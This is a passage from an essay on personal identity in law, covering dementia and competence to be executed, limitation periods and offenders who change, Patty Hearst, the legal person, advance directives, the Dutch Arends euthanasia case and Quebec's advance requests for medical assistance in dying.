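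In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the Supreme Court of the United States held by five votes to three that a state may execute a prisoner who has forgotten his crime, provided he understands the reason for his sentence. If dementia prevents him from understanding it, the state may not execute him. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, pointed out that people can understand the American Civil War without remembering it. She added that someone who has forgotten their first day of school can still understand their mother's account of how they were sent home for hitting a classmate.

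Kagan added that memory loss can matter when combined with other problems. Someone who forgets everything he hears may be unable to remember an explanation of his sentence. The Court sent the case back because the Alabama judge might have thought that only delusions counted. The three dissenters objected that Madison's lawyers had asked the Court to decide whether forgetting was enough, and then argued something else. Madison died in prison in 2020.

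The story about the classmate shows that understanding doesn't require memory, but it assumes that you are the same person as the child who hit the classmate. Otherwise, it would not explain why the school punished you. Kagan did not need to defend this assumption because Madison's lawyers never claimed that he was not the man who shot Schulte.

Understanding a sentence also doesn't show that the prisoner deserves it. An innocent man on death row may understand why the state wants to execute him. The Court's rule governs when a state may carry out a sentence, on the assumption that the prisoner still deserves it. The Court justified the rule by saying that executing someone who can't grasp the sentence has no value as retribution and "offends humanity".

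### Ralph Menzies

Utah courts faced a similar case in 2025. Ralph Menzies had kidnapped and murdered Maurine Hunsaker, a 26-year-old mother of three, in 1986, and developed vascular dementia on death row. A judge found him competent in June, and the state planned to execute him by firing squad on 5 September. His lawyers asked for a new assessment, saying his dementia had worsened, but the judge refused.

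The Utah Supreme Court stopped the execution on 29 August. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Utah Supreme Court Stays Ralph Menzies’ Execution* (2025) explains that the judge had weighed the state's evidence, including recorded phone calls, when he should have considered only whether Menzies's own evidence justified a new hearing. One expert had asked Menzies about his crime and his sentence. Even when the questions hinted at the right answers, he could not say that the state was going to execute him for what he had done.

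In November, a state psychologist who had found Menzies competent a year earlier concluded that he no longer was (Knox, 2025, *A state evaluator says Ralph Menzies is too ill with dementia*). Menzies died on 26 November, apparently of natural causes, before a hearing planned for mid-December, so the courts never decided whether his dementia had made him too ill to execute.

Hunsaker's husband told the Associated Press that he had a "happy feeling" when he heard of her murderer's death. Her eldest daughter had opposed the execution because she thought it wrong to kill a killer. Neither seems to have doubted that the man with dementia was the same man who had committed the murder.

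### Why old crimes go unpunished

The passage of time can protect even an offender who has no illness. A limitation period is the time after a crime within which the state must prosecute it. Roman law set a period of twenty years for most crimes. English judges rejected limitation periods for serious crimes because they tried those crimes in the king's name and held that time does not run against the king. The rules still differ greatly from place to place, so whether the woman in the cell could face trial depends on where the shop was.

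| Place | Time limit | Could a court try her after 40 years? |
|---|---|---|
| England | None for serious crimes, six months for most minor ones | Yes |
| South Carolina and Wyoming | None | Yes |
| Iowa | Three years for most felonies (serious crimes) | No |
| US federal law | Five years for most felonies, none for capital crimes | No |
| Switzerland | Up to 30 years, depending on the crime | No |
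| Germany | Up to 30 years, but none for murder | No |

In the United States, the time limit for prosecuting the same crime can also differ between states. For arson, it is three years in Iowa and twenty in Ohio. Fleeing usually does not help an offender, because time spent on the run does not count toward the limit.

Lawyers usually justify these limits by pointing to something that gets worse with delay. Diamantis argues that none of the usual justifications works.

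One justification for time limits on prosecution is that evidence decays as witnesses die or forget. But prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so poor evidence should mostly help the defendant, and DNA lasts for decades. Another justification is that people should eventually be able to stop worrying about prosecution. Diamantis replies that it is unclear why a criminal has earned this peace of mind, and that he could get it by giving himself up. The Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposals for American criminal law, suggests that the community's wish for retribution fades, but a victim's injuries may last for life.

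The economic argument against punishing old crimes is that distant punishments deter very little. Most people care less about distant harms than about immediate ones, and criminals may be especially short-sighted. Diamantis gives the example of someone to whom paying five dollars in a year feels like paying two dollars now. At that very steep rate, a punishment five years away feels about 1% as bad as the same punishment today, so the threat of ten years in prison starting five years from now would deter about as much as five weeks starting immediately. Since prison is expensive, the argument goes, punishing old crimes would waste money. Diamantis answers that other potential criminals see the punishment and can't be sure that they too will avoid arrest for five years. The state could also give longer sentences to people it catches late.

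He also objects that most of these justifications don't explain why limits are nearly always longer for more serious crimes. Witnesses to a murder don't forget more slowly than witnesses to a theft, and a murderer has more to worry about than a thief.

This is less of a problem if we weigh the reasons against each other. Suppose the value of punishing a theft is 10 and a robbery 40, and the drawbacks of prosecuting either, including the risk of error, start at 5 and grow by 1 a year. The theft stops being worth prosecuting after 5 years and the robbery after 35. Diamantis could reply that a wrongful conviction for robbery does more harm than one for theft, so the drawbacks should grow faster for robbery. That would narrow the gap, but closing it would require every drawback to grow in proportion to the seriousness of the crime, and the use of police and court time doesn't.

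In Diamantis's own view, limitation periods implicitly reflect the idea that offenders change. After enough time, a trial would probably lead to punishing someone who no longer has the character that led to the crime. Limits are longer for serious crimes because those crimes come from deeper traits, which take longer to change. He cites Mott's finding that people support punishment less as the years pass.

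One difficulty is that courts applying these limits never ask whether the offender has changed. A thief who is proud of the theft can escape prosecution once the time is up, while a repentant murderer usually cannot. Diamantis replies that judges can't observe character and might be biased, so a fixed rule based on how people typically change is safer. He also argues that the time limit doesn't run while a pattern of crime continues. American law treats some conduct this way, such as a long-running embezzlement. But separate burglaries normally have separate limits, so a man who burgles a house every six years may be safe from prosecution for all but the latest, though a rule based on lost criminal character should not protect him.

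### Youth, and a defendant of 97

Courts in many countries punish young offenders less severely than adults. In 2005, the US Supreme Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, and in 2010 it banned life sentences without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone. In 2012 it banned automatic sentences of this kind for juvenile murderers, and in 2016 it said that they were only for those "whose crimes reflect irreparable corruption". But in 2021 it held that a judge can impose one without finding that a young murderer is beyond reform.

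There are two reasons for this leniency. A 15-year-old may be less to blame for a crime than an adult would be, because he is more impulsive and gives in more easily to his friends. This reason would apply even if he never changed. The second reason is that he may change a great deal in the years after the crime.

Diamantis relies on the second reason and thinks it applies well beyond the age of 18. In 2016 American arrests for property crime peaked between the ages of 15 and 19, and arrests for murder and aggravated assault peaked after 20. He takes this to show that violent dispositions typically fade later, so the age of adulthood for violent crimes should be in the mid-twenties. Many American states do the opposite and send teenagers accused of the worst crimes to adult courts. But arrest figures are an uncertain guide to character. As he notes, people may also stop offending because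 they marry, find work or become physically weaker, and someone who stops only because of physical weakness hasn't improved in character.

The trial of Irmgard Furchner illustrates the first reason on its own. In 1943, aged 18, she became a secretary to the commandant of Stutthof, a Nazi concentration camp near Danzig, and she worked there until 1945. German law then set a time limit on prosecuting even murder, but parliament extended it in the 1960s and abolished it in 1979, largely so that courts could go on trying Nazi killers. Furchner's trial began in 2021, when she was 96, but a youth court heard the case because she had been under 21 when she worked at the camp. In December 2022 the judges convicted her of being an accessory to more than 10,500 murders and gave her a two-year suspended youth sentence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the verdict in August 2024, and she died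 in January 2025.

Trying a woman of 97 in a youth court makes sense as a way of judging how mature she was when she worked at the camp, though it sounds absurd, particularly as German youth law aims mainly to educate. German judges may apply youth law to someone who was between 18 and 20 at the time of the offence and still developing like a juvenile, whatever that person became later. In Khoury's terms, the youth sentence reflected how much she was to blame at the time, regardless of what she was to blame for at 97.

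Near the end of the trial, Furchner said she was sorry for everything that had happened and regretted having been at Stutthof. Diamantis distinguishes regret, which any decent person can feel about a crime, from guilt, which makes sense only for the person who did wrong. He thinks someone whose character has changed enough should feel only regret. Furchner's statement could express either, but most survivors would presumably want her to feel guilt, even if she had changed completely.

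### Treating a changed offender as someone else

Diamantis proposes that a person should share a "criminal identity" with an earlier offender only if she still has enough of the character traits that disposed the offender to commit the crime. The more serious the crime, the more she must have changed to count as someone new. He rejects memory as the test because someone might forget a horrific crime simply because they didn't care about it. On this test, Madison's amnesia wouldn't make him innocent, although Diamantis opens his article with the case and counts the amnesia as evidence that Madison is a different man. Madison's guilt would depend on whether he had lost the traits that led him to shoot Schulte.

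Diamantis's proposal resembles Khoury's view that blame fades as the attitudes behind an act disappear. But Khoury thinks the offender remains the same person and becomes less to blame, whereas Diamantis wants courts to treat her as a different person who is innocent of the crime. He means this only for criminal law. A woman who goes bankrupt escapes her debts but keeps her relatives, and an offender with a new criminal identity would likewise keep her relatives and her contracts.

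He suggests several reforms:

- Legislators should set a time limit for every crime, including murder, with shorter limits for younger offenders. They should not extend a limit because new DNA evidence has turned up, since that doesn't show that the offender is unchanged.
- Every prisoner serving life should have regular chances of parole. More than 160,000 Americans were serving life sentences when he wrote, nearly a third of them with no such chance.
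- Restrictions on former prisoners, such as bans on voting or on certain jobs, should expire. England already lets many people treat old convictions as if they had never happened, provided they don't reoffend.

He would exempt sexual crimes against children from the time limits because he thinks the disposition behind them lasts for life. His evidence is that psychologists have found no way to change paedophiles' attraction to children. But being attracted to children isn't the same as being disposed to abuse them, and many people who abuse children aren't paedophiles. By his own standard, any of these offenders might have changed too.

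One worry is that criminals could escape punishment by changing themselves, perhaps with a pill. Diamantis replies that criminals can already escape by killing themselves, and that people would not alter their characters lightly. If the pill did remove the disposition to commit crimes, those who took it would need neither reform nor detention. He also argues that the pill could reduce crime. In the American figures he uses, about 55% of offenders have a significant criminal record. If all of them took the pill and stopped offending, the number of other offenders would have to more than double, from 45 to 100 for every 100 current offenders, before crime increased. This assumes that everyone with a record would take the pill. The argument also does not address victims, who may want the offender punished even if he will never hurt anyone again.

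Chad Flanders, a legal scholar whom Diamantis quotes, thinks it unrealistic to expect criminal law to adapt to changes of identity. In his view, American criminal justice doesn't accept that offenders become different people. It makes an exception for children only because we doubt that they were fully responsible for their acts in the first place. Diamantis offers limitation periods as proof that the law already accepts something like his theory. If the ordinary reasons for these periods are together enough to justify them, they don't prove this, and Furchner's case fits Flanders's account of youth better than Diamantis's theory.

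Other critics say that time isn't enough without repentance. Rinat Kitai-Sangero argues that marrying, studying or changing jobs doesn't make someone undeserving of punishment if she still sees nothing wrong in what she did. Diamantis answers that it is a mistake to demand repentance from someone who is no longer the wrongdoer. But he is assuming that she is no longer the wrongdoer, which the critics deny.

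The same problem affects his strongest claim, that keeping a changed prisoner locked up is no different from jailing an innocent person who happens to look like the criminal. Unlike the lookalike, the prisoner was at the scene of the crime, unless she is *numerically* a different person. Diamantis is asking when courts should treat people as different, and he says he isn't trying to settle whether they are. To justify treating her like the lookalike, he needs an independent argument that someone who loses a bad character no longer deserves punishment. Khoury offers one. If it succeeds, courts could release her for that reason without saying that someone else committed the crime.

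### Patty Hearst and Tania

In *Patty Hearst Reconsidered*, Ferzan looks for a place in criminal law for a defence based on changes of identity. In February 1974 the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small group of armed revolutionaries, kidnapped Patty Hearst, a 19-year-old heiress, from her home in California and kept her blindfolded in a closet. Ten weeks later, calling herself Tania, she helped them rob a bank. She later fired a gun to free two of them after a shoplifting incident, and stayed with the movement when she could have left. When police arrested her in September 1975, she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla", but after meeting her lawyer she became Patty Hearst again.

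At her trial she said she had acted out of fear, but the jury convicted her, and she received a seven-year sentence. President Carter cut it short after she had served less than two years, including time in custody before the trial, and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

If Patty Hearst's kidnappers really had brainwashed her into becoming the revolutionary "Tania", one could ask whether Tania was to blame for being a revolutionary. Ferzan regards this as a general question about responsibility, because nobody fully chooses their own character. She asks whether the woman on trial was the same person who robbed the bank, a question that arises only because Tania went back to being Hearst.

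Ferzan thinks identity could matter to criminal law in three places, one of which is deciding whether someone is a responsible agent at all. In the film *Memento*, a man who can't form new memories pursues revenge without knowing that he has already taken it. Ferzan argues that someone with no lasting projects can't reason about what he does in the way the law expects. This exemption would be very narrow and wouldn't apply to Hearst, who had projects both as Tania and afterwards.

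Identity could also matter to the rule that a defendant must have performed a voluntary act. A woman who has amnesia and a new character decades after a crime might claim that an earlier occupant of her body committed it. Huey Newton, a founder of the Black Panther Party, claimed a lack of control rather than a different identity when prosecutors accused him of killing a policeman. He said he had been unconscious after another officer shot him, so if his body fired the gun, he didn't control it. Hearst remembered being Tania, and Ferzan suggests that she probably kept enough mental links for the robbery to count as her own act.

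The remaining possibility is an excuse for defendants who committed the crime but have changed too much for punishment to be fair. Parfit suggests that desert weakens as an offender's links to their younger self weaken, but Ferzan disagrees because she thinks it matters which links remain. She imagines two offenders caught after twenty years. Alex has lost most of his links to his younger self but keeps his memories of the crime and the character that led to it. Betty is much the same as ever, except that she now uses her old appetite for power to do good. On a simple count of links, Betty should be punished more than Alex, but Alex is the one who still has the traits that made him deserve punishment.

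The woman in the cell could use this excuse while admitting that she robbed the shop, so she would not have to claim that the police arrested the wrong person. But Ferzan expects it to succeed very rarely, because most people still identify with who they were and may feel guilty about things they did decades ago. Ferzan would look for a combination of changed character, lost memory and the passage of time, which is much more than Diamantis requires.

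Any such excuse would also need a date on which to measure the change. Duress and insanity excuse people because of their condition during the crime, so what happens afterwards can't create or remove the excuse. Hearst was still Tania when the police arrested her but had stopped being Tania by her trial. The journalist Jeffrey Toobin, whose history of the case Ferzan uses, thinks she acted in her own interest throughout, first with her kidnappers and then with her lawyers. A jury deciding whether Tania had gone would have had to rely largely on the word of a defendant who had a strong reason to say so.

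## The legal person, and decisions that bind a later self

Lawyers use "person" differently from philosophers. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties, and a human being is generally the same legal person from birth to death, however much their mind changes. This is why the court could try Patty Hearst as a single defendant, whatever the jurors made of "Tania", the name she took after she was kidnapped.

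Boniolo traces the legal use of "person" to Roman law, where *persona* meant someone governed by the rules about people rather than the rules about things. The term covered human beings from birth onwards. Locke called "person" a forensic term, but courts never adopted his account of what a person is.

A legal person need not have a mind. A company is a legal person, and it can sue over a contract that nobody now working there remembers signing. The law doesn't have to follow biology either. In medieval England, a monk who took his vows was dead in law, so his heirs inherited his land while he was still alive. Modern law has mostly given up such exceptions. In 1993 the House of Lords treated Tony Bland as a living man, though his injuries had left him permanently unconscious. On McMahan's view of what we are, he had already ceased to exist.

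### Capacity, one decision at a time

The law also considers a person's present mental state when determining whether she can make her own decisions. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult has capacity unless it is established that she lacks it. Capacity depends on the particular decision and the time it needs making, so a woman with dementia may be able to decide who should visit her but not whether to sell her house. A person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice. She has to retain it only long enough to choose, so a man who, like K.C., could not recall the previous day might well have capacity for many decisions.

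A person who loses the legal capacity to make decisions is still bound by the ones she made earlier. Suppose a woman takes out a mortgage at 55 and can no longer understand it at 75. She can't take out another one, but she still owns the house and owes the bank, and someone with authority over her affairs will make the payments with her money. If the change in her mental state had produced a new legal person, the bank would have nobody to collect from.

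Advance decisions bring the two rules into conflict. Under the Act, an adult with capacity can refuse a treatment in advance. If she has lost capacity by the time doctors consider that treatment, they must respect her refusal as if she had just made it. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in a signed and witnessed document which states that it applies even if her life is at risk. She can withdraw the refusal while she has capacity. It fails if she has done something "clearly inconsistent" with it, or if circumstances have arisen that she didn't foresee and that would probably have changed her mind. It is less clear whether something she does *after* losing capacity should count as inconsistent.

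In Parfit's example, a young Russian needs his wife's promise to restrain his later self. When a woman signs an advance decision, the law restrains her later self, who may be unable to understand what she signed.

### The someone else problem

Some philosophers think such a document has no authority, because the patient is not the person who signed it. David DeGrazia, a philosopher who discussed the argument at length in 2005, called this the "someone else problem". Porteri (2018), in *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

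1. One person's written wishes have no authority over another person's treatment.
2. A person lasts only as long as there is psychological continuity.
3. Severe dementia can destroy psychological continuity.
4. So a patient with severe dementia may not be the person who wrote the directive.
5. If she isn't, the directive has no authority over her treatment.

Porteri replies that people who fear dementia fear it as something that will happen to *them*. They do, but they could be mistaken. She also cites Robert Olick on the argument's practical consequences. If the earlier person no longer exists, she has died. Life insurers would then need a new definition of death, and family law would have to specify that her children are not the new patient's children. These consequences are awkward, but they don't show that the argument is wrong, and the law has dealt with a similar problem before, when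 medieval lawyers settled the affairs of living monks.

A better reply is that the argument doesn't produce a lasting new person whose wishes could overrule the directive. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) presents Parfit as requiring strong connectedness between the two times, which a patient with almost no memories of her earlier life would lack. But Parfit required only an overlapping chain of strong day-to-day connections, and dementia usually advances slowly. On his measure, the chain breaks when the links over a single day fall below half the normal number. Suppose a healthy person has 10,000 links, and a patient has 4,000 left and keeps all of them from Monday to Tuesday. She is below the line of 5,000, so the woman in the bed on Tuesday is not the person who was there on Monday. By this reasoning, the person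 who signed the directive has gone, but no lasting person has taken her place.

Allen Buchanan reached a similar conclusion by a different route in a 1988 article, "Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem". He argued that brain damage severe enough to end someone's identity would almost certainly also destroy the abilities that make anyone a person. If so, the directive doesn't override another person's right to decide, because there is no other person. Its authority would then resemble our authority over what happens to our bodies after death, except that the patient can still suffer, which limits what anyone may do to her. Buchanan also thought we should require only a little continuity for identity, since contracts, promises and punishment all depend on people remaining the same people over time.

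The someone else problem therefore arises only when brain damage is severe enough to end one person but mild enough to leave another. Lyreskog imagines a possible example in which doctors regrow Fenix's brain after a disease has emptied it. Such cases are hard to find among people with dementia, because their abilities decline along with their memories.

Wijsbek and Nys accept that someone with severe dementia may not be a person, but they think she is still the same human being, and that we are fundamentally human beings. They treat being a person as a phase of a human life, like being a teacher. This preserves the directive's authority, but it means saying that the patient lacks the full moral status of a person. Lawyers don't have to say this, since she remains a legal person until she dies.

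### Margo

Even if the patient is the woman who signed, it doesn't follow that doctors should do what she wrote. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that they should. He distinguished experiential interests, such as having pleasant days and avoiding pain, from critical interests in living the kind of life one thinks good. People often give up comfort for a friend or a project, and it would be insulting to stop them for their own good. Dworkin thought critical interests concern the whole of a life, including an ending the person can no longer assess, and that they take priority whenever the two conflict.

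Dworkin considered the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. Firlik, a medical student, had described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known". Dworkin supposed that years earlier she had signed a document asking not to be treated for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's, or even asking someone to end her life. He thought her earlier wishes should prevail, however happy she was.

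Rebecca Dresser thinks carers should instead assess the patient's present interests. Competent adults care about privacy and dignity, but these may no longer affect how well life goes for someone with severe dementia. Following a patient's old instructions could then harm her for the sake of something she no longer cares about. Dresser also has doubts about identity in dementia, but this argument is just as strong if Margo has been the same person all along.

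A possible answer is that losing a value is different from rejecting it. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom Wijsbek and Nys quote, compares dementia with the conversion of Saul, who persecuted Christians and became Saint Paul. Paul gave up Saul's values, so we can no longer use them to judge what is good for him. A woman with dementia hasn't given up her values, which have "only disappeared beyond the horizon". This resembles Korsgaard's view that it matters how a person came to change, and it seems right for someone who can no longer value anything. But Agnieszka Jaworska thinks that many patients in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's keep a limited form of autonomy. If Margo could still care about new things, and not merely enjoy them, she might have changed her mind.

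Another worry is that healthy people can't know what dementia will be like. The philosopher Emily Walsh points out that someone horrified by the thought of watching *Teletubbies* may one day enjoy it. Wijsbek and Nys reply that we can talk to people with dementia and watch how they live, and that some people object to the condition however it feels. Den Hartogh thinks being happy with the *Teletubbies* would be the "culmination" of the horror.

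Wijsbek and Nys don't fully agree with Dworkin. They argue that treating someone against her will violates her autonomy but declining to kill her does not, because nobody has a right to be killed by a doctor. They also claim that pleasant experiences give a patient no reason to go on living unless she has made them one of her critical interests. That seems too strong, because it would imply that a contented dog loses nothing by a painless death, and most dog owners would disagree.

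### A sedative in the coffee

Wijsbek and Nys discuss a case that has tested these arguments in court. The patient, a Dutch woman they call Mrs Cornel, was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease in 2012. Her mother had spent her last twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. Mrs Cornel wrote a directive asking for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still passably conscious". When she updated it in 2015, her family doctor was convinced that she was still competent. The new version asked for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". She also signed a standard clause accepting that a doctor might act on the request at a time when she would have changed her mind had she been fully conscious.

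She entered a nursing home in March 2016. A former teacher, she gave the other residents tasks as if they were her pupils, then hit and bit the staff who intervened. She no longer recognised herself in the mirror. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told the nurses about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But Marinou Arends, the home's geriatrician, asked her three times whether she wanted help to die, and she never said yes and once answered that this would be going too far.

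Arends consulted two independent doctors, the staff and the family, who all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive were met. One morning, without telling her what was going to happen, Arends put a sedative in her coffee. When Arends later gave the injection, Mrs Cornel half rose, and her son-in-law gently laid her back while Arends finished. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

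Prosecutors charged Arends, the first doctor to stand trial under the Dutch euthanasia law of 2002, with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. The patient's daughter told the court that Arends had freed her mother from a "mental prison" (DutchNews.nl, 2020), and the judges acquitted Arends in 2019. The procurator general then asked the Supreme Court to clarify the law for other doctors. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*, the prevailing view among doctors seemed stricter than the law, which had left them uncertain.

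The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that a doctor may act on a euthanasia request written earlier by someone who now has advanced dementia. The court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) lists the conditions. The patient must have specifically asked for euthanasia if dementia leaves her unable to express her will. Her suffering must be unbearable, with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor should consult two independent colleagues instead of one. The patient's behaviour or words may also rule euthanasia out, for example if they show that her condition isn't the one she described.

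A medical disciplinary tribunal had given Arends a warning because it saw no room to interpret the directive. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a doctor may also infer what the writer intended from other circumstances. The phrase "when I deem the time is right" does need interpreting, because read literally it leaves the choice to a later self who turned out to be unable to make it. Wijsbek and Nys attribute the wording to the Dutch medical association's requirement, still in force in 2015, that patients confirm the request at the time of euthanasia. A geriatrician had told Mrs Cornel about this requirement.

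They also think it was pointless to ask her for confirmation, since she didn't understand what euthanasia was. If so, her twenty daily requests to die can't have been requests for euthanasia either. The requests could still be evidence that she was suffering, and the ruling allows doctors to use a patient's behaviour in this way. Her words can show whether she is in the state she feared, but they can't cancel her instructions.

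The ruling affects few people directly. Dutch doctors reported 6,126 cases of euthanasia in 2018, of which 2.4% involved dementia and only two involved severe dementia. Later in 2020, the committees that review these cases responded to the ruling by relaxing their guidance to doctors, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020).

### Quebec's register

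Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical assistance in dying since 30 October 2024. According to Magennis and Carlson (2026), in *Bill C-41 and Advance Requests for MAiD*, an adult making a request must have capacity and already be diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that will take that capacity away. The adult describes the signs of the illness that would make them want to die, and the province keeps the request in a register.

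The health ministry had counted 1,110 requests by 3 July 2025 (MSSS, 2025), and the Gouvernement du Québec had counted 1,752 by 31 October, after one year. The rate was about 140 a month up to July and about 160 a month afterwards. By 31 October, Quebecers had also registered 176,234 ordinary advance medical directives. Any competent adult can use these to accept or refuse certain treatments, and doctors must follow them. That register is nearly nine years older, and its users don't need a diagnosis.

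These figures count requests, not deaths. Most people who made one in the first year could presumably still decide for themselves, so the figures don't show how doctors judge when a request should take effect. Advance requests are unusual because they require that judgement. In the year to March 2025, 6,268 people in Quebec died with medical assistance, an average of 44 days after signing their request, according to the Commission sur les soins de fin de vie's *Rapport annuel d'activités* (2025). Someone with early Alzheimer's, by contrast, may be signing for a self several years in the future.

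Doctors in Quebec have also faced a legal risk, because the federal Criminal Code still prohibits what the province allows. Quebec's prosecutors issued directives meant to reassure them, but some doctors held back for fear of prosecution, according to AQDMD's *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026). AQDMD campaigns for assisted dying, so it has an interest in stressing the obstacle. In October 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-41, which would remove the obstacle, and in November Members of Parliament sent the bill to committee (Murray, 2026, *MPs send assisted dying bill to committee after Commons vote*). Each province would still have to pass its own law before anyone there could make an advance request. Alberta has already passed a law that forbids these requests, though it isn't yet in force.

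### What the rules assume about persons

All these rules assume that the patient is the person who signed. The assumption matters because nobody can sign away someone else's life. A woman's will can give her house to her niece, but it can't authorise doctors to do anything to the niece. Legislators don't need a theory of why the patient is the one who signed. Animal and brain-based views both imply that Mrs Cornel was, and a stage theorist can say that she had the right sort of predecessor. The law guarantees the same result by treating the patient as the same legal person until death.

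The rules differ over how much the present patient counts, and that disagreement isn't about identity. Since 2021 Canadian federal law has let a dying person who has already qualified for assistance in dying, and has agreed a date, waive the need to consent again if she loses capacity first. The doctor must stop if she refuses or resists by words, sounds or gestures, whether or not she understands what is happening. Involuntary responses to being touched don't count. Under that rule, the outcome in Mrs Cornel's case would have depended on whether her half-rising was a reflex. The Dutch rule gives more weight to the earlier woman's judgement, as Dworkin would, but requires that the later woman be suffering. Bill C-41 has a similar condition. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026), a person would have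 to be suffering intolerably when she received assistance, even if everything she had described had happened.

So neither the Dutch law nor the Canadian bill would let a doctor end the life of someone as contented as Margo. English law sets no such condition on refusing treatment. If Margo had validly refused antibiotics in advance, foreseeing that she might be happy, and had since done nothing inconsistent with the refusal, her doctors would have to let her die of pneumonia.
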